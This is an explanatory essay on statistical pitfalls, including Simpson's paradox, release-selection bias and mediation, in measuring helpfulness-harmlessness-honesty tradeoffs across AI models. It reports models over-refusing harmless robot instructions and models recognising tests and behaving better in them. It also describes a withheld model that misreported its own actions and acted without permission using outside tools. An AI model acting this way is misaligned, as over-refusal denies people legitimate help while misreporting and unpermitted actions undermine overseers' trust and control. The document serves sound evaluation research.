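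*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared a broader set of open models and found a weaker relation with size. It measured detection as the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is chance. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance, and the best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. These models are far smaller than Mythos 5.2, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

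If post-training matters this much, adjusting for capability cannot remove the whole error. Of two equally capable models, one may recognise tests more often because its developer trained it differently, and its better behaviour in tests will still look like real harmlessness after the adjustment. Instruction tuning also makes models more helpful, so it could raise helpfulness and apparent harmlessness together and hide a tradeoff even from a researcher who measured capability perfectly.

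## Differences between developers, model families and release dates

Equally capable models from different developers differ in their training text, what their developers want them to refuse, and how they word refusals. Each of these differences can affect several scores at once. A correlation across many developers' models therefore combines differences between developers with differences among each developer's own models, and these can push the correlation in opposite directions.

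### Simpson's paradox with two developers

Suppose two developers each release three models:

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60 | 70 |
| A2 | 65 | 65 |
| A3 | 70 | 60 |
| B1 | 80 | 90 |
| B2 | 85 | 85 |
| B3 | 90 | 80 |

Within each developer's models, 5 more points of harmlessness always go with 5 fewer points of helpfulness, a correlation of −1. Across all six models the correlation is +0.71, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox, because developer B's models score higher on both.

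The covariance, which is the correlation before dividing by the standard deviations, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(h,s) = \underbrace{\text{average covariance within developers}}_{-16.7} + \underbrace{\text{covariance of developer averages}}_{+100}$$

If developer B led by 8 points on each aim instead of 20, the second part would shrink to 16 and the overall correlation would be −0.02. The aims would look unrelated, even though the tradeoff within each developer's models would be as steep as before.

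The paradox can also create an apparent conflict. If a cautious developer's three models score 80, 85 and 90 on harmlessness and 60, 65 and 70 on helpfulness, and a permissive developer's three models score 60, 65 and 70 on harmlessness and 80, 85 and 90 on helpfulness, then each developer has improved both aims together, but the correlation across the six models is −0.71.

Even when two groups have the same internal correlation, results from one may not carry over to the other. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested language models on invented data in which students' grades rose with study hours overall (+0.63) but fell with them inside each subgroup (about −0.96). Models that saw examples from one subgroup predicted grades in another very badly, because the line relating study hours to grades differed between subgroups. Likewise, a developer can't use a tradeoff among another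 developer's models to work out how many points of helpfulness a safer model would lose.

### A hospital robot and 72 models

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (April 2026) found almost no relation across all models but a strong one within two families. They had 72 models control a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model read an instruction and either refused or chose one of the robot's 11 skills, such as picking up an object or switching a machine on or off.

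The 270 harmful instructions cover nine kinds of misconduct, including abuse, theft and breaches of privacy. One tells the robot to push a patient out of bed, and another to ignore a sounding alarm. GPT-5.4 rewrote each instruction as a harmless one of similar structure and length, replacing the harmful action instead of just adding "do not". This pairing makes it hard for a model to do well on both sets by reacting to words like "medication" or "life support".

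GPT-5.4 also judged the answers. It counted a violation when an answer to a harmful instruction broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. An over-refusal was an explicit refusal of a harmless instruction. Violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, with a mean of 54.4%. Over-refusal rates averaged 11.9%, and 44 of the 72 models were below 10%.

| Models | Rank correlation of violations with over-refusals | p-value |
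|---|---|---|
| All 72 | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7 Claude models | −0.89 | 0.007 |
| 7 Gemini models | −0.82 | 0.023 |

A negative correlation here means that models with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions. All three correlations would be positive on the common scale used earlier for refusal studies.

The overall figure is near zero partly because some models do badly on both tests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 57.0% of harmless instructions, more than any other model, yet every Llama model committed violations on more than 60% of the harmful ones. Under the threshold model, the Claude models seem to differ mainly in how readily they refuse, while models from different families also differ in how well they recognize harm.

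The idea of a frontier leads to a similar explanation. The Claude models averaged a violation rate of 13.5% and the Gemini models 28.0%, compared with 80.7% for the Llama models. A model with many violations is probably well inside the frontier and can become safer without refusing more harmless instructions, while a model with few violations has less room to do so.

One experiment in the study fits this explanation. Nakao and Takemoto gave the 17 models with violation rates above 80% reminders to be a responsible AI. Each model was compared with itself, so differences in family, size and release date cannot affect the result. Average violations fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, while over-refusal rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Most of the changes were small, but MedGemma 4B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. The experiment included only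 the least safe models, so it cannot show how the same reminders would affect over-refusal in a Claude model.

### How strong is the evidence within families?

The correlations are imprecise because each family has only seven models. The usual 95% intervals run from about −0.98 to −0.43 for Claude and from −0.97 to −0.18 for Gemini, and even these are rough with such small samples. Models from the same developer are also not independent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 presumably share much of their post-training, so seven models may provide no more information than three or four unrelated ones.

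The researchers also chose these two families after seeing the data. They had noticed high over-refusal rates in Claude Opus 4.6 (33.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (25.9%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (34.4%). They do not report the same correlation for the GPT, Llama, Qwen or Gemma families. Multiplying the p-values by six, the number of families they could have chosen, raises Claude's to 0.04 and Gemini's to 0.14.

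However, that correction treats each family separately. If there were no relation in any of the six families, the probability that at least two would have p-values of 0.023 or lower would be under 1%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain both results, although the true probability is higher than this calculation suggests because models within a family overlap.

The models in each family also differ in several ways at once, which is a harder problem. The Claude models come in three size classes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and three generations (4, 4.5 and 4.6). The Gemini models range from version 2.5 to 3.1, and the researchers could not switch off extended reasoning in the Pro models as they did for other models. A correlation within a family could therefore reflect size, generation or reasoning as well as caution.

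Among the Claude models, the newest refused more harmless instructions, and violations fell over time. Among the Gemini models, the older 2.5 versions refused the most harmless instructions, and later ones refused far fewer. If each new generation was more capable in both families, greater capability alone can hardly explain why Claude became more cautious and Gemini less so. It seems more likely that the two developers adjusted their models' caution in opposite directions, and that both error rates changed as a result.

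The combination of fewer violations and more over-refusals would reflect a real tradeoff if a single change in training caused both. But a developer could also make two separate changes between generations, such as teaching a model to refuse abusive commands and, independently, making it more hesitant around medical equipment. It is impossible to tell from the published rates which of these happened. The Claude and Gemini results are therefore good evidence that fewer violations came with more over-refusals in these families, but weaker evidence that this was unavoidable.

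### Size and release date among open-weight models

Newer models committed fewer violations in the study, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate across all 72. To separate the effects of date and size, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a mixed-effects model to 45 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose size is therefore known. Such a model estimates effects shared by all families while letting each family have its own average level:

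$$\text{violation rate}_i = 0.692 - 0.105\,\text{size}_i - 0.130\,\text{date}_i + u_{\text{family}(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters. Both size and date are measured in standard deviations from their averages, $u$ is the family's own level, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. A model one standard deviation larger than another from the same family and date is predicted to have a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 15.4). The predicted rate is 13.0 points lower for a model one standard deviation newer (8.5 to 17.6). An analysis of all 12,150 individual responses gave the same pattern.

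The estimated variation between model families was practically zero once size and release date were accounted for. Taken literally, this means that knowing whether a model is a Llama or a Qwen does not improve a prediction based on its size and release date. The researchers call this result suggestive because four families are too few to measure such variation well. The analysis also leaves out every Claude, Gemini and GPT model with an undisclosed size, so it does not explain why the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models.

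Nakao and Takemoto see the effect of release date as a sign of better safety training. That is plausible, but a newer model of a given size is usually more capable as well, so the estimate combines both kinds of progress. The estimate also covers only violations. They did not fit a statistical model relating violations to over-refusals with size and date held fixed, which would test for a tradeoff more directly.

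In this analysis, models in the same "family" share ancestry but not necessarily a developer. Fourteen of the open-weight models are general-purpose Llama, Qwen or Gemma models that developers fine-tuned (trained further) for medicine. Seven of the 14 had fewer violations than their general-purpose counterparts, and the average difference was only 3.4 points. The UltraMedical versions were safer than their counterparts, while OpenBioLLM, Meditron3 and Aloe were less safe. Later training can therefore make models with the same base differ in safety.

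Hasan and Biswas reach a different conclusion about families after testing models on toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. They found that refusal and harmful compliance varied less across generations of Llama and Qwen than between the two families, and suggest that a single model is reasonably representative of its family. But neither difference between families was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14), and they had few generations to compare. The Gemini results are a clear counterexample, because later versions over-refused much less than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

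### Treating the base model as a common cause

Researchers can study differences between models that share a base far more precisely with hundreds of fine-tuned versions of that base than with seven models. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,500 models from a public leaderboard in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They treated the base model as a confounder that affects every benchmark score, and used a method called Hierarchical Component Analysis to try to work out which capabilities influence which others.

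The leaderboard has six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a required format, and the others test reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The method assumes that three hidden capabilities produce the six scores:

$$x = Gz, \qquad z = A_k z + \Omega_k^{1/2}\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a model's list of scores and $z$ its list of capabilities. The matrix $G$ converts capabilities into scores and is the same for every base model. $A_k$ contains the strengths of the causal arrows between capabilities for base model $k$. The values in $\varepsilon$ are separate influences on each capability, such as different kinds of fine-tuning, and $\Omega_k$ sets how much each influence varies. The arrows must point the same way for every base model and cannot form a loop.

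The method finds the direction of the arrows in three steps:

1. For each base model, it looks for weighted sums of the benchmark scores that vary independently across the fine-tuned versions. These sums estimate the separate influences in $\varepsilon$.
2. It compares the sums between base models. If a capability has no causes among the others, the sum for its influence should use the same weights for every base model, apart from scale. The sum for the next capability in the chain can differ between base models only in how much of the first it adds or subtracts.
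3. It tries every possible order and keeps the one that leaves the influences closest to independent.

The best fit came from four base models: the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the resulting graph, general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics:

general reasoning → instruction following → mathematics

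There was also a weaker direct link from general reasoning to mathematics. The link from instruction following to mathematics was about twice as strong for the Qwen models as for the Llama models.

Jin and colleagues tested that link by fine-tuning models to follow instructions. The results support it for the Qwen models but not for Llama-3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score rose from 33% to 50% and its mathematics score from 23% to 28%. Llama-3-8B's IFEval score rose from 12% to 50%, but its mathematics score stayed at 5%. The leaderboard's instruction-tuned versions improved more in mathematics on average, but they may also have had other training.

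The start of the chain is less certain. When the researchers added two smaller base models, the first capability changed from general reasoning to a mixture that contrasted reasoning with instruction following and mathematics. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained. The researchers warn that the graph applies only to the base models they studied.

None of the six benchmarks contains harmful requests or tests whether a model's answers match its beliefs, so the graph provides no evidence about harmlessness or honesty. IFEval measures one part of helpfulness. The researchers also analysed an older leaderboard that included TruthfulQA and found a chain from truthfulness to general reasoning to mathematics. But TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy, so this is not evidence about honesty either. Studying the three aims this way would require testing hundreds of fine-tuned versions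 of each base model for harmful compliance, over-refusal and lying.

A single capability score for all models may weight abilities in a way that suits some model families poorly. When the researchers ran principal component analysis separately for eight common base models, five gave nearly the same three main components, and the other three models gave clearly different ones. The researchers also estimated missing scores for versions of Qwen2.5-14B. Using data only from versions of that model generally worked better than using the whole leaderboard, despite the smaller sample. In one test, the typical error fell from 12.4 points to 7.0.

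Grouping models by base does not remove every bias. Jin and colleagues point out that developers may choose Qwen models for mathematical projects because they expect those models to improve more. The Qwen and Llama versions would then differ in their further training as well as in their base model. The same could happen with safety if developers who care most about it prefer a particular base model.

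### Better advice without safer advice

In *HEARSAYBENCH*, from October 2026, a strong relation between two scores across models nearly disappears within two model families. The benchmark contains 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances limit what they can do, such as a migrant worker whose employer has taken her passport. Its "capability" score measures whether the person could follow the model's advice, which is closer to helpfulness than to general capability. Its harm score measures whether following the advice would be safe. Both scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

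| Comparison | Feasibility of advice | Safety of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.92 to 3.63 | 2.95 to 2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 to 3.63 | 2.80 to 2.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.02 to 3.60 | 2.80 to 2.85 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.75 to 4.17 | 2.59 to 3.08 |

Across all 15 models, the published scores for feasible and safe advice have a correlation of 0.92. But in the Claude and Gemini families, feasibility rose by about 0.6 to 0.7 points while safety changed by 0.11 or less. The two Gemini Flash models give the cleanest comparison because they differ in generation but not in product line. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception. It gave clearly safer advice than GPT-5.5, mostly because it was less likely to expose people to physical harm.

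Four weak models that do badly on both scores account for much of the 0.92 correlation. Without them, it is 0.65. Subtracting each family's average from its models' scores leaves only the differences within families. The correlation is then 0.80 if OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models are counted as a separate family, but it falls to 0.21 without GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Six of the 15 models are the only members of their families and contribute nothing to either figure, so the result depends largely on one developer's progress.

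These scores show no tradeoff, because more feasible advice was not clearly less safe in any of the four comparisons. This does not contradict the robot study, because that study mainly tests when a model refuses, while a model can avoid many of the harms in *HEARSAYBENCH* by understanding the person's situation better.

### What adjusting for family removes

Subtracting each family's average score removes any influence that shifts the scores of all its models equally. Such influences can include shared training text, a developer's lasting policy on dangerous topics and a characteristic style of refusal. The subtraction also removes constant judge bias, such as a tendency to misclassify one developer's polite warnings as refusals. In the first worked example, it would reveal the correlation of −1 that developer B's overall lead had hidden.

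Subtracting each developer's average scores can remove useful evidence. If one developer accepts more over-refusal to prevent harm and another makes the opposite choice, the difference between their averages reflects the tradeoff. Subtracting the averages leaves only the smaller differences among each developer's own models, which may all have nearly the same policy. A study should therefore report the correlation between family averages as well as the one within families.

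Changes between generations remain after the adjustment. For example, the later of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions compared earlier was much less likely to refuse harmless prompts, even though the developer and product name were the same. A new generation may also combine a larger model, better training examples and a different policy. Adding release date to the analysis removes a steady trend over time but not a sudden change of policy, and it cannot separate changes that always occur in the same release.

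## How choosing which models to release can create a tradeoff

Almost every model in these comparisons is public because its developer judged it good enough to release. Developers train many versions they never publish, and they choose which versions to release partly on the qualities that researchers later compare. This selection alone can create a negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the strength of the correlation depends on how the developer chooses.

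### Berkson's hospital patients

The statistician Joseph Berkson described this kind of bias in 1946. Two diseases can be unrelated in the general population but related among hospital patients, because either disease can put someone in hospital. His example was diabetes and cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder).

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have diabetes, 100 have an inflamed gallbladder and 10 have both, the number expected if the two diseases are unrelated. A hospital admits everyone with either disease, along with 81 of the 810 people who have neither. Of the 100 patients with diabetes, 10% also have an inflamed gallbladder, compared with 53% of the 171 patients without diabetes. A doctor who saw only these patients might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder. The percentages differ because the patients without diabetes were all admitted for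 some other reason, which for 90 of them was an inflamed gallbladder.

The same thing happens if a developer releases a model whenever the sum of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores is high enough. Release, like admission, is then a collider, a common effect of the two things being compared. Suppose the developer measures both scores in standard deviations from the average of all its candidates and releases those with a total above zero. A candidate that scores −1 on helpfulness must then score above 1 on harmlessness, while one that scores 1 on helpfulness only has to score above −1. If the two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, the released models average 1.53 on harmlessness in the first group and 0.29 in the second.

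### How large the effect is

The size of the effect follows from the variances of the sum and the difference of the two scores. Let $h$ be helpfulness and $s$ harmlessness, with correlation $\rho$ among all candidates. Whenever two scores have equal variances, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(h+s) - \text{Var}(h-s)}{\text{Var}(h+s) + \text{Var}(h-s)}$$

because the top equals four times the covariance and the bottom four times the variance of either score. Among all candidates, the sum has variance $2(1+\rho)$ and the difference has variance $2(1-\rho)$.

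For normal scores with equal variances, the sum and the difference are independent. A rule that looks only at the sum therefore leaves the variance of the difference unchanged, but it cuts the variance of the sum to some fraction $k$ of what it was. Among released models the correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{released}} = \frac{(1+\rho)k - (1-\rho)}{(1+\rho)k + (1-\rho)}$$

The fraction $k$ depends only on how selective the developer is. If the developer releases candidates whose sum lies more than $a$ standard deviations above average, then

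$$k = 1 + a\lambda - \lambda^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density, $\Phi(a)$ is the share of the distribution below $a$, and $\lambda$ is the average of the values that remain. Releasing the better half means $a = 0$, so $\lambda^2 = 2/\pi$ and $k = 0.363$. For unrelated scores, the correlation among released models is then $(0.363-1)/(0.363+1)$, or −0.47. Releasing the top 10% gives $a = 1.28$, $k = 0.169$ and a correlation of −0.71.

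Selection can also turn a true positive correlation negative. With $\rho = 0.30$ and the better half released, the formula gives a correlation of $(0.472-0.7)/(0.472+0.7)$, or −0.19, among the released models. The table gives other cases, including a rule that requires each score separately to be above average.

| Release rule | True correlation 0 | True correlation +0.30 | True correlation −0.30 |
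|---|---|---|---|
| Best 90% by total | −0.17 | +0.14 | −0.45 |
| Best half by total | −0.47 | −0.19 | −0.67 |
| Best 10% by total | −0.71 | −0.52 | −0.83 |
| Above average on each score | 0.00 | +0.14 | −0.09 |

These figures are for a developer that considers only the total. Real decisions also depend on cost, timing and competitors, and internal tests differ from public benchmarks. If the total explains only half the variance in what the developer bases its decision on, releasing half the candidates turns a true correlation of zero into −0.19 instead of −0.47, and releasing 10% turns it into −0.26 instead of −0.71.

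A developer may also pick the best of several checkpoints instead of using a fixed bar. Picking the one with the highest total out of ten cuts the variance of the total to 34% of its original value, which gives a correlation of −0.49 across many models chosen this way. This assumes the ten checkpoints differ from each other as much as models from separate projects do. Checkpoints from one project are usually more alike, and if half the variance is between projects, the correlation is only −0.20.

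Adjusting for capability does not remove this bias. In the earlier case, helpfulness and harmlessness correlate with capability at 0.80 and 0.60, and with each other at 0.48 only because both depend on capability. If developers release only the half of models with the highest combined helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the raw correlation among released models is +0.02, so the two aims look unrelated. A researcher who then adjusts for a perfect measure of capability gets −0.22, although the true correlation at equal capability is zero. If developers release only the top 10%, the adjusted correlation is −0.44.

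### Rules that hide a tradeoff

With a separate minimum for each score, unlike a minimum for the total, strength on one aim cannot make up for weakness on the other, so unrelated scores stay unrelated. If there is a real tradeoff, the minimums mainly narrow the range of both scores, which makes the tradeoff harder to detect. In the last row of the table, a true correlation of −0.30 shrinks to −0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 20 or 30 models.

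Selecting on a common cause also hides correlations, an effect statisticians call range restriction. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (Price, 2026) gives an example with two rare diseases in mice. Both come from abnormalities in the genes for white hair, so a few white mice get them and grey mice never do. The diseases are correlated across all mice, but a laboratory that breeds only white mice will not see the correlation.

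If developers choose which models to release on capability alone, capability has the same role as hair colour. In the example where capability produces a correlation of 0.48 between the aims, releasing only the more capable half of models reduces the correlation to 0.26, and releasing only the top 10% reduces it to 0.14. In the other example, the correlation was +0.20 overall but −0.58 at equal capability. Releasing only the more capable half changes the overall correlation to −0.16. This negative correlation is real, because the selection only removed some of the variation in capability that had masked it. Adjusting for capability gives the right answer in both examples, provided post-training has not changed that capability.

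Some release rules make the aims look more compatible than they are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks rather than the three aims themselves, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Under a rule like this, only less capable models can pass with weak safeguards. If capability and safeguard strength were unrelated among all candidates, and the rule blocked only those with above-average capability and below-average safeguards, the two would correlate at +0.30 among the models that passed. Helpfulness usually rises with capability, so more helpful models would also appear safer. The effect on measured harmlessness may be smaller, since some safeguards, such as monitoring, are not part of the model.

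Developers also have different standards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares developers' written policies for dangerous capabilities and finds that they share many elements, but that each takes a distinct approach to risk. The consequences depend on how the standards differ.

In the first example, two developers both judge models by their total score on the two aims, but one releases the better half of its candidates and the other only the top 10%. Their candidates are equally good on average, and the two aims are unrelated among them. Among released models, the correlation between the aims is −0.47 for the first developer and −0.71 for the second. If a study includes the same number of models from each, the overall correlation is weaker, at −0.34, because the stricter developer's models are better on both aims. Subtracting each developer's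 average score makes the bias worse, changing the correlation to −0.58.

Suppose instead that one developer selects only on harmlessness and the other only on helpfulness, with each releasing its top 10%. Helpfulness and harmlessness remain unrelated within each developer's models, but their correlation across both developers' models combined is −0.57. Subtracting each developer's averages removes this correlation completely. If a study reports correlations both within and between developers, readers can therefore distinguish this situation from selection on a total, but they still can't distinguish selection on a total from a real tradeoff within each developer's models.

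### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor because it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and because it continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). But it was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

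This is clear evidence that developers select on honesty and harmlessness, but it doesn't fit the rule that creates a tradeoff. If OpenAI had added up the model's qualities, its better performance on tasks could have made up for the deception. Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" sounds more like a separate minimum. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes OpenAI as having to balance the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like adding up qualities. A company can do both, by setting a minimum for the worst behaviour and judging the models that meet it on their overall quality.

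Leaving out GPT-6.1 Astra, which was strong at completing tasks and weak on honesty, makes helpfulness and honesty look less opposed. Selecting models by their total score on both aims instead creates a negative correlation, because it removes models that are mediocre or poor on both. Such models rarely make the news, because nobody is surprised when a developer drops them, so reported cases like this one are weak evidence of how common that kind of selection is. Zeff calls it rare for a major developer to abandon a release over safety.

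A study of OpenAI's public models would include GPT-6.1 Terra but not the more troublesome model from the same generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) covers Terra's behaviour on tests that include deceptive interactions with users.

It also matters whether OpenAI dropped the model or repaired it. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. According to Zeff, the company planned to work on the safety of its next models instead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though it failed to report obstacles more often, so the company evidently does not require a model to hold steady on every measure of honesty.

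Training weak models further can produce the same bias as discarding them. Suppose a developer trains every model until the total of its two scores reaches the bar. The finished models then all have nearly the same total, so those that score higher on one aim tend to score lower on the other. The correlation between the two scores across these models approaches −1, even though each model may have improved on both aims during training.

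Choosing between checkpoints leaves less evidence than cancelling a launch. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that, before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers spent several months with snapshots from different stages of its training and safety work. Such tests give a developer enough information to choose between snapshots, but they do not show that OpenAI chose GPT-4o's final version that way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a period of internal use with alignment tests, during which a model can also fail before the public gets access.

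### Filters after release

Researchers select again when they decide which released models to study. The two selections combine if researchers take the top of a leaderboard that ranks models by the same total the developers used. If developers release the better half of their candidates and researchers study the top fifth of those, the study contains the best 10% of all candidates. Unrelated aims would then correlate at −0.71, compared with −0.47 among all released models. A leaderboard that ranks only by capability mainly narrows the range of capability among the models studied.

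Missing data can have a similar effect. If *POLAR-Bench* had required official scores on several capability tests instead of one, it would have kept only the models whose developers had published them all, and developers have an obvious reason to publish good scores more readily than bad ones.

Dropping models that produce too many invalid outputs is harder to judge, because outputs can be invalid for more than one reason, including that a weak model may fail to follow the required format. On InjecAgent, weaker models tended to produce fewer valid outputs, so requiring a minimum share of valid outputs would mostly remove weak models and narrow the range of capability.

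A cautious model may instead refuse in ordinary prose, which an automatic scorer can't read as a valid answer. If a study drops models for too many formatting errors or refusals, a model that refuses often can stay in only by being very good at the format. This makes competence and refusal correlate positively among the remaining models, the opposite of the bias from releasing models by their total. If competence and refusal are unrelated and count equally toward validity, dropping the worst half gives a correlation of +0.47. Dropping one model in 20 gives only about +0.11, so losing one or two models this way biases a study only slightly.

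### Measuring and correcting the bias

None of the studies described so far measures how much choosing which models to release changes the correlations between helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Measuring this directly requires scores for models that developers held back, but *OR-Bench*, the audit of agent safety benchmarks and the hospital robot study all tested models that were already public.

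Developers could supply those scores without releasing the models, by running the same public benchmarks on every serious candidate and publishing the results, noting which one they released. Researchers could then measure the bias directly by comparing the correlation across all candidates with the correlation across released ones. The candidates should be at about the same stage of training, because early snapshots are worse at everything and including them would make the aims correlate positively.

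Even complete records would not show all selection. Price points out that selection can prevent some cases from existing, as in a laboratory that breeds only white mice. Similarly, a developer that tries a training recipe on a small model and dislikes the result may never train a large one, so there would be no large model to score.

If researchers know each model's probability of release, they can weight the released models to account for the unreleased ones. For example, a developer might have 400 candidates, of which 100 are strong on both helpfulness and harmlessness, 100 only on helpfulness, 100 only on harmlessness and 100 on neither. If it releases 80, 40, 40 and 10 of them respectively, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness among the released models is −0.13. Dividing the number released from each group by that group's probability of release restores the original 100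 per group and a correlation of zero.

This method fails if some kinds of model have no chance of release. If the developer releases none of the candidates that are weak on both aims, the correlation among released models is −0.33, and weighting changes it to −0.50. Weighting cannot restore the empty group, but it enlarges the two groups that produce the apparent tradeoff. Strict release standards create this situation. Outsiders also don't know the release probabilities the method needs.

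Simulation requires no data on unreleased models, but the researcher must assume a release rule. The researcher generates thousands of imaginary candidates with a chosen true correlation, applies the rule to select as many released models as the real study has, and records the correlation among them. Repeating this for many true correlations and several rules shows which combinations could have produced the published result. Simulation can also handle cases that are hard to express in a formula, such as uneven scores, several developers, or releasing the best of ten candidates. However, very different rules may reproduce the same result, so simulation can test whether selection could explain a correlation, but not whether it did.

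For a rule based on the total, a formula gives rough bounds without any simulation. Rearranging the earlier result recovers the true correlation $\rho$ from the observed one, $r$:

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

An observed correlation of −0.20 could be accurate if developers release every model. It would imply a true correlation of +0.29 if they release only the better half, and +0.60 if they release only the top 10%. Unless we have some idea of how selective developers are, we cannot tell from a correlation this weak whether the aims conflict.

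Release selection is less able to explain strong correlations, and it seems unlikely to account for most of the 0.89 correlation that Cui and colleagues found between refusing toxic and harmless prompts. That figure amounts to a correlation of −0.89 between harmlessness and the part of helpfulness that consists of answering harmless requests. If the two aims were unrelated among candidate models, developers selecting on the total would have to release about one candidate in 3,500 to produce it. Even the weak end of the usual 95% interval for 32 models, about −0.79, would require them to release no more than about 3%. These figures are rough because refusal rates are not normally distributed and models from one family are not independent.

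By the same calculation, selection is harder to rule out for the seven Claude models in the hospital robot study. Their correlation was also −0.89, but with so few models the interval extends to −0.43. Selecting models by their total score could produce a correlation of −0.43 between unrelated aims if Anthropic released slightly more than half of its candidates.

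## When safety training changes capability itself

Safety training can reduce helpfulness directly, by making a model refuse harmless requests, and indirectly, by making it worse at the tasks it attempts. Controlling for capability measured after safety training leaves out the indirect loss, because that loss occurs through capability. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, and use mediation analysis to measure the direct and indirect effects separately.

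### Direct and indirect effects

Let $T$ be 1 for a model that gets safety training and 0 for one that does not. Each model has two possible levels of final capability, $M(1)$ with the training and $M(0)$ without it. $H(t,m)$ is how helpful the model would be with training status $t$ and capability $m$. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, distinguish four effects, building on work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

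$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= E[H(1,M(1)) - H(0,M(0))] \\
\text{natural direct} &= E[H(1,M(0)) - H(0,M(0))] \\
\text{natural indirect} &= E[H(1,M(1)) - H(1,M(0))] \\
\text{controlled direct at } m &= E[H(1,m) - H(0,m)]
\end{aligned}$$

$E$ is the average over models. The natural direct effect is the change in helpfulness if safety training left each model's capability at the level it would have had without the training. The natural indirect effect is the further change when capability moves to its level after training, and the two effects add up to the total effect. The controlled direct effect instead fixes capability at one level $m$ for every model.

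If the relationships are linear, with $M = a_0 + aT$ and $H = h_0 + bM + cT$ plus random noise, the formulas become simple:

$$\text{natural direct} = \text{controlled direct} = c, \qquad \text{natural indirect} = ab, \qquad \text{total} = c + ab$$

Suppose safety training lowers capability by 2 points, each point of capability adds 1.5 points of helpfulness, and extra refusals lower helpfulness by another 2 points. The indirect effect through capability is $-2 \times 1.5 = -3$, the direct effect is −2, and the total is −5. A model that would have had capability 50 and helpfulness 80 ends up with capability 48 and helpfulness 75. A researcher who adjusts for final capability compares it with a model without safety training at capability 48, whose helpfulness is 77, and reports a loss of 2 points. That estimate is correct for the direct effect but leaves out the 3 points of helpfulness that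 the developer's model lost through lower capability.

The linear formulas also hold only if safety training lowers scores by the same amount at every level of capability, which it may not. If a stronger model is better at recognising harmless requests, refusals might lower its score by 2 points and a weaker model's by 4. The controlled direct effect then depends on the level at which the researcher fixes capability.

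### How a hidden cause can erase the conflict

Even the −2 is correct only if nothing else raises or lowers both final capability and helpfulness. Suppose the quality of a developer's training data, $U$, improves both and is unrelated to whether the model gets safety training:

$$M = -2T + U, \qquad H = 1.5M - 2T + U$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $H = -5T + 2.5U$, so the total effect is still −5. But $U$ also equals $M + 2T$, and putting that into the second equation gives

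$$H = 1.5M - 2T + (M + 2T) = 2.5M$$

A regression of helpfulness on safety training and final capability therefore gives safety training an effect of exactly 0. Three models, with scores relative to an arbitrary zero, illustrate why:

| Model | Safety training | Data quality | Capability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | No | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If safety training reduces capability, comparing equally capable models can hide its effect on helpfulness. For example, models A and B could be equally capable and equally helpful even though only B had safety training. B might match A's capability only because its developer had better data, which also made B more helpful. Without safety training, the same data would have produced a third model, C, that was more capable and more helpful than B.

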